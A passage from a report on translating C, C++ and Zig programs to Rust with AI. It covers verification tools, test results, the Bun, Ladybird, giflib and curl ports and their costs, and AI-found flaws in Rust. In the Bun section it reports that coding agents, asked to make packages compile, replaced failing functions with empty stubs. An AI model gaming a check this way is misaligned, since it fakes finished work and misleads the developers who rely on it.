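Another approach is to compare the language model's Rust version with one produced by fixed rules. *VERT* (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) compiles the original program to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers can run, and then uses a rule-based tool to turn the WebAssembly into Rust. The result is very hard to read, but it should behave like the original, so it can be used to check the more readable version that the language model writes.

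VERT can compare the two programs on random inputs, or it can use *bounded model checking*. This method treats the inputs as unknowns, which lets it cover all their possible values at once. However, it follows each loop only up to a set number of rounds. If the limit is ten, it misses an error that first appears in round eleven. A full check also proves that no loop runs past the limit, but this can take too long for complex programs. VERT used Claude 2 to translate 1,394 short programs, and the translations passed random testing for 54% of them and bounded model checking for 42%. Claude 2 is long out of date, but these checks have the same limits with any model.

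A reference version also produces a definite result where C defines none. Addition in WebAssembly wraps around, so for the overflowing average, VERT would normally accept only −397,483,648 and reject both the panic and the sensible rewrite.

*C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (Kim, Ryu and Hong, 2026) uses a more permissive standard called *refinement*, which requires that everything the Rust program can do is something the C program could have done. Once a C program's behaviour is undefined, it could have done anything, so any Rust behaviour is acceptable. By this standard, the panic, the wrapped number and the rewrite are all correct for the two large numbers. The rewrite would still fail on −3 and 0, unless the proof could assume that positions are never negative.

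Refinement is the better standard for most ports, because closing a security hole means changing what the program does in these undefined cases. But it doesn't protect an owner whose other software depends on the wrapped number. Only a comparison with the old compiled program would reveal that problem.

Kim and colleagues' tool, R2C2, compiles the C and Rust programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that compilers for both can produce. AI agents then write a proof of refinement, and Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies it. Because Rocq rejects faulty proofs, nobody has to trust the agents, which is a big advantage over AI-written tests, where a mistake can go unnoticed.

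R2C2 checked translations of 519 small C programs from VERT's benchmark. It proved 486 correct and three wrong, using counterexamples that VERT and another checker had missed. It could not decide the other 30. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a translation took 23 minutes and cost $2.91 on average.

At that price, cost is no obstacle for small programs, but program size still limits what can be proved. R2C2 handles programs with one public function, and the largest real example so far is a small image-compression library. The proofs also rely on the researchers' descriptions of what library functions do, and an error in one of those descriptions could make a proof worthless. *Heimdall* (2026) also requires a formal equivalence check before it accepts a translation, but only for eBPF programs, small programs that run inside the Linux kernel. Nobody has yet proved that a translation matches the original for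 a program close to the size of mujs, which is itself much smaller than a browser.

### What C++ adds

Much more of a function's behaviour is hidden in C++ than in C, where most of it is visible in the function's code. When a C++ variable goes out of scope, its *destructor* runs automatically and may close a file or release a lock. The same call may run different functions depending on the object's class, and templates generate code that appears nowhere in the source. A translator that works on one piece of code at a time can easily miss such behaviour.

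*Req2Rust* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lists the behaviours to preserve, including errors, side effects and resource handling, before it writes any Rust. The system then designs and writes the Rust project, and repeatedly checks the result against the list and the C++ source. On seven projects of about 5,000 to 15,000 lines, its translations passed 91.9% of tests on average, compared with 69.5% for Claude Code, a general coding agent, using the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On five modules of the OpenHarmony operating system, of 10,000 to 27,000 lines, the figures were 87.9% and 45.4%.

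All of these translations compiled. When the researchers removed the check on behaviour, the seven projects still compiled, but the average pass rate dropped to 28.1%. In a messaging library, for example, the version produced without the check recorded that a requested operation had finished and woke the code waiting for it, but never called the function the user had registered for that event.

The comparison with Claude Code probably exaggerates the difference in behaviour. Much of the difference comes from that same messaging library, where Claude Code passed 3.3% of the tests, largely because it had changed the interface of functions that the tests call. Without that library, the averages are about 91% and 81%. The change matters because other programs depend on a library's interface, but it is easier to notice and fix than a wrong result.

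Req2Rust's code also contained more unsafe Rust than Claude Code's, which in this case was a good sign. The OpenHarmony window manager has to call the system's drawing service, and such calls need `unsafe`. Claude Code's version had no unsafe code because it mostly kept a record of the windows in its own Rust code instead of making those calls, so it could not have replaced the original.

### Problems that the tests don't measure

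Passing tests also shows little about how a translation fails, how fast it runs or how easy it is to maintain. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (Tadesse, Nitin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of automatic translations of seven GNU coreutils programs, including `cat`, `head` and `tail`, with versions that people had written in Rust. One set came from c2rust, another from C2SaferRust, which uses a language model to improve c2rust's output, and the third from TranslationGym, which uses a model to translate the C directly. The researchers collected warnings from Clippy, Rust's standard style checker, and from GPT-4o, and examined a selection by hand.

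The newer translators removed some unsafe and C-like code but introduced new problems, including possible panics, slower code and risks when several threads share data. Clippy reported no panic or thread-safety problems in any version, while GPT-4o reported some in every version, including the human-written ones. The human versions still did best overall.

The researchers did not confirm that these warnings were defects, and they did not time the programs. The thread-safety warnings matter little for tools like `cat` that run in a single thread, though they would matter if someone reused the code in a multithreaded program. Counting warnings per thousand lines also makes long translations look better. c2rust's `pwd` has 5,859 lines and the human version has 163, so at the same rate c2rust's would have 36 times as many warnings. Reboot does report timings, and in five of its six interpreters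 the typical test took 28% to 51% longer than in C.

The individual examples are more convincing than the counts. TranslationGym's function for resizing a block of memory panics if the new size is zero, while C2SaferRust's can return a null pointer and let the program continue. In another function, C2SaferRust removed the `unsafe` label but still read from a raw pointer. This reduces the amount of unsafe code by one measure, but makes the function more dangerous to use, because any safe code can now call it with a bad address without causing a compiler error.

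The researchers criticise a third function, which sets the program's name for error messages, for its C-like handling of text. The function also contains a mistranslation. If someone runs `/src/.libs/lt-cat`, a path that a build tool might create, the C code detects the `/.libs/` directory and shortens the name to `cat`. C2SaferRust's version takes the text after the last slash and checks whether it ends in `/.libs/`. That text can't contain a slash, so the check always fails and the name is never shortened. The consequences are trivial, but C2SaferRust keeps a translated function only if the program's tests pass, and those tests missed this mistake.

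## Complete ports of 2026 and the objections to them

In 2026 several development teams used AI to write Rust ports of code they maintained or relied on, and then put those ports to use. The largest was a port from Zig, a newer language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer.

### Bun's half a million lines

Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Anthropic, whose coding agent Claude Code runs on Bun, bought it in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the port. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, works at Anthropic and used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5 for the port, so his account also advertises his employer's product.

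Many of Bun's bugs came from combining JavaScript's automatic memory management with Zig's manual cleanup. In Zig, the programmer has to write the cleanup everywhere it is needed. Forgetting it leaks memory, and doing it twice can crash the program. A Rust type can include its own cleanup code, which runs whenever a value of that type goes out of scope.

Sumner decided to port everything at once and keep Bun's design, so that the Rust would closely resemble the Zig and his team could still navigate it. He left making the code idiomatic for later. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then went through every field of every data structure, traced how the program used it, and proposed how long its memory should live. Two more agents challenged each proposal. The resulting table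 of lifetimes supplied the ownership information that Zig, like C, doesn't record.

The first trial covered three of the 1,448 files. One agent wrote the Rust, two reviewed it against the Zig original and the guide, and another applied the corrections. Sumner kept roughly this arrangement for the whole port. He told the reviewers to assume the code was wrong, and showed them only the changes, without the writer's reasoning. In one case they noticed that the new code passed memory to a C library and freed it before the library used it. The code compiled because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

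Early in the full run, agents undid each other's work through Git commands. Sumner banned those commands and divided about 64 Claude instances among four copies of the code. At their peak they wrote 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. Splitting the program into about 100 separately compiled packages then revealed some 16,000 compiler errors. When Sumner asked for packages that compiled, the agents replaced failing functions with empty stubs, a problem Intel also found in its libgit2 port. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the stubs stopped appearing within hours.

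Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. The Linux suite has about 60,000 tests, containing nearly 1.4 million individual checks. In two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May, 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six platforms and Sumner merged the port into the main code. He had checked that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

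The agents had translated 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code, not counting comments, for about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. By July, the Rust version had fixed 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. One was a memory leak in the function that bundles a project's files. After 2,000 runs, the Zig version used 6.7 gigabytes and the Rust version 0.6. About 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust were inside unsafe blocks. Most of these blocks were a single line dealing with a C or C++ library. Bun still uses those libraries, and a fifth of its own code was C++ before the port, so Rust protects only part of the program.

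### A check that deleted the work

Sumner also lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Simplified, one of them looked like this:

```
assert(insertStale(file) == index);           // Zig
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == index);   // Rust
```

An assertion stops the program if a condition is false. One assertion in Bun also calls `insertStale`, which adds a file to the list that Bun's development server uses to update a page when its code changes. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program evaluates its argument in every build. Rust's `debug_assert!` is a macro, and in release builds the compiler removes the whole line, including the call. Page updates therefore worked in debug builds but failed for some users of the release build.

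Another regression triggered Rust's bounds checks. The agents had left a placeholder value in the code that stores file names, with a comment that they would replace it later. The placeholder cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit and hit an indexing mistake that the agents had copied from the Zig code. The Rust version stopped with an error, whereas Bun's Zig builds for Linux and macOS, which had no bounds checks, would have written past the end of an array.

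Claude Code has used the Rust version of Bun since 17 June, and according to Sumner hardly anyone noticed. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) still listed Bun as a finished rewrite at the end of October. That suggests the team has kept the port, but it isn't evidence that the port is reliable. Sumner's count of regressions dates from 8 July, when the new version was available only as a preview, so the true number is probably higher.

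### Comparing every output

Two smaller projects went beyond tests and compared the old and new code directly.

Ladybird is a new web browser written in C++. Its JavaScript engine turns a script into a tree of statements and expressions, and then into *bytecode*, simple instructions for an interpreter to run. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) describes how Ladybird's founder ported these stages to Rust in about two weeks, directing Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with hundreds of small prompts. The port is about 25,000 lines of Rust, and he estimates that it would have taken him several months by hand.

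Kling required the Rust and C++ versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output. He found no regressions in 52,898 tests from the official JavaScript conformance suite or in 12,461 of Ladybird's own. He also browsed the web with both versions running at once and compared their output for every script. Comparing outputs in this way gives much stronger evidence than a test suite alone, and it was possible because nearly everything these stages do ends up in the bytecode. A window manager or a network server has no single output that is so easy to compare.

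Kling had also picked a convenient part of the browser. He rejected Rust in 2024 because it doesn't suit the deep class hierarchies that browsers use to represent web pages, and the stages he ported are fairly separate from those. The port is therefore a good example of translating C++, though not the hardest C++. In August Ladybird (2026) reported that CSS parsing and painting had moved to Rust too. The browser didn't reach its alpha release until November, so a mistake would have affected few people.

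Google's engineers had Gemini translate giflib, a C library of about 3,000 lines that reads GIF images, into Rust. The Rust version keeps the original function names so that existing C programs can still call it. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the port as a way to reduce memory vulnerabilities. A Taiwanese news report, *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026), says people had to correct Gemini's handling of pointer ownership and lifetimes, especially where the Rust code interacted with C.

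The engineers then decoded more than 30 million real GIFs and checked that the images matched bit for bit. Six days of differential fuzzing added 200 million runs and exposed two flaws in the original C. The decompression code mishandled an unusual case, and an earlier patch had introduced a write past the end of a buffer. Outside researchers later reported the second flaw independently, but by then Google was running the Rust version.

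The library was old, but the flaw came from a more recent patch. That bears on Google's argument that most of the flaws in old code have already been found. Old C code that is left in place still gets fixes, and every fix can add another memory error.

### What a line costs

The cheapest known port of a large program may be one of two AI rewrites of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet. The developer of that rewrite claims to have spent $8,600, according to *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl and had no part in the rewrites, counted 185,000 lines of C in the original and 340,000 lines of Rust in the rewrite.

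| Estimate or port | Cost per line of old code | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Industry estimate for rewriting by hand, quoted by Wallach | $1,000 | How much the cost varies between programs |
| Budget of the Great Refactor | $1 | Upkeep after the project ends |
| Bun | $0.31 | Salaries, test machines and all work after the merge |
| curl rewrite | $0.05 | Upkeep |
| Intel's libgit2 port | $0.02 | Tests and most repairs |

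The $1 figure comes from a plan that nobody has carried out, though it includes staff and checking. Bun's 31 cents covers only the use of the model. Since the merge, the team has gone through 11 rounds of AI security review, set up continuous fuzzing and fixed the regressions. Bun also had a very large test suite, which took years to build. The owner of an old program without one would have to pay for tests first, and they could easily cost more than the translation.

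For a well-tested program whose developers are still around, AI probably cut the cost of porting by a factor of between five and fifty. The factor of about 3,000 that comes from dividing $1,000 by 31 cents is almost certainly wrong. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well could have ported it in a year. At $300,000 each, that would have cost about $1.70 a line. His estimate looks optimistic, since each engineer would have to port more than 700 lines every working day, but even ten times that cost would be $17 a line.

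The time saved may matter more than the money. Sumner says he would never have paused bug fixes and new features for a year, so the realistic alternative was to keep the Zig code.

### Are the old tests good enough?

Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust.

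One answer is that tests of a port only have to catch new bugs. If they missed an old bug, the port may still contain it, but users are no worse off. Rust's compiler helps by rejecting many of the memory errors that tests are bad at finding. "Unreviewed" is also too strong, because AI reviewers checked every change and Sumner read much of the Rust beside the Zig, although no person read all of it.

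But Kelley is right that the tests were not enough, because at least 19 new bugs got through even though every test passed. If the tests don't cover part of the program, they will miss both old and new bugs there, and a complete port changes every part at once.

The best remedy is probably to compare the port with the original program, as Kling and Google did. Willison (2026), commenting on the Ladybird port, argued that a good conformance suite and a trusted version to compare with make this kind of work much safer. Bun's team also had the old version, but Sumner doesn't describe running the two side by side on real workloads. That is harder to do for a program that uses networks and disks than comparing bytecode, but it might have caught the page-update bug.

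Kelley also doubts that all of Bun's improvements are due to Rust. Sumner attributes a speed gain of 2% to 5% largely to a cross-language optimisation, which Kelley says Zig supported all along. Much of the reduction in Bun's size came from separate engineering work that the team could have done in Zig. Sumner also writes that the team fuzzed the Zig version around the clock, but Kelley says team members told him they did no fuzzing.

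Kelley proposes spending more engineering time on finding bugs instead, as the developers of TigerBeetle, a database written in Zig, have done. Bun's results don't rule out that this would have worked too, because the port came with months of unusually close attention to bugs. Automatic cleanup is the clearest benefit of Rust itself. Sumner's team had tried to fix the bundling leak in Zig but didn't trust the change enough to merge it.

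### Keeping up with curl

Stenberg objects that writing code once was never the hard part. He thinks AI could copy curl because models had trained on its code for years and it has excellent documentation and thousands of tests. The copying took a little over three weeks, during which curl's developers merged more than 300 changes, including about 200 bug fixes that the copy lacks.

This is a strong argument against a copy made by outsiders. They could have AI translate each new change, as Stenberg himself suggests, since curl averages only about 11 a day. But somebody would still have to answer bug reports, and the copy would always depend on the C project. The argument is much weaker when a program's own developers do the port. Bun's team stopped developing the Zig version, so the port has no original to fall behind.

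The choice of language also affects upkeep, which may be the hard part. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google's Android developers rolled back Rust changes a quarter as often as C++ changes and spent 25% less time reviewing them. However, most of that Rust was new code, and a close translation of C may be harder to work on.

Stenberg also questions how much a port would improve security. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 (17%) of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl's developers had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. That share is far below the usual 70%. Rust programs can still have other kinds of security flaws. Ubuntu, a version of Linux, has replaced basic commands such as `cp` and `rm` with Rust versions written mainly by people, and Botmonster Tech counted 44 security advisories for them, none about memory errors.

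The 17% probably understates the benefit, because attackers exploit memory errors disproportionately often. Even so, curl is a poor candidate for a complete port, because its C code has few memory errors left to remove and its many users would notice any small change in behaviour. A neglected parser of the same length would be a better choice, if someone wrote the tests first.

### Flaws in Rust itself

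Ports to Rust rely on the promise that safe code can't corrupt memory. In late 2026 two teams used AI to find exceptions.

Rust's standard library provides safe versions of common tools such as lists and strings, but many contain unsafe code. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* points out that developers typically record their reasons for believing this code is sound only in comments. Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched the library with an AI system called Hyenas and found several memory errors, some of which let a program written entirely in safe Rust cause undefined behaviour. In *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, Bae (2026) traces the errors to unsafe code that wrongly relied on other code not panicking halfway through an operation, on user-supplied functions being correct, or on the underlying system behaving as expected.

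Anthropic found flaws in the Rust compiler. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find places where software breaks its own implicit rules, and concludes that the simplest worked best. In the compiler's case, *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude tried to prove that safe Rust really is safe and found dozens of counterexamples. One is a five-line program in safe Rust that reads memory after it has been freed, because of a flaw that had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

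More such flaws will probably turn up, because the models are improving quickly. *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that of 21 known bugs in other software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15.

Rust therefore guarantees memory safety for safe code only if the compiler and all the unsafe code that the safe code relies on are correct. For most ports this changes little. An attacker usually controls a program's input, not its source code, so a compiler flaw helps the attacker only if the program already contains the unusual code that triggers it. A flaw in the standard library is more worrying, since many programs may use the affected function. But the Rust developers can correct it in one place, and other developers then only need to rebuild their programs with the new version, whereas the developers of a C program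 must find and fix its own memory errors one by one. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a contest to prove the library correct, which the foundation and Amazon's cloud division launched in November 2024.

The flaws matter more where Rust is the only defence. After porting giflib, Google removed the sandbox that had isolated image decoding. This made the slowest requests faster, but if a memory error remains in the port's unsafe code or in Rust itself, an attacker now has one less barrier to get past. That risk may be acceptable for three thousand well-tested lines, but a large port with thousands of unsafe blocks, such as Bun, would be much safer with a sandbox.
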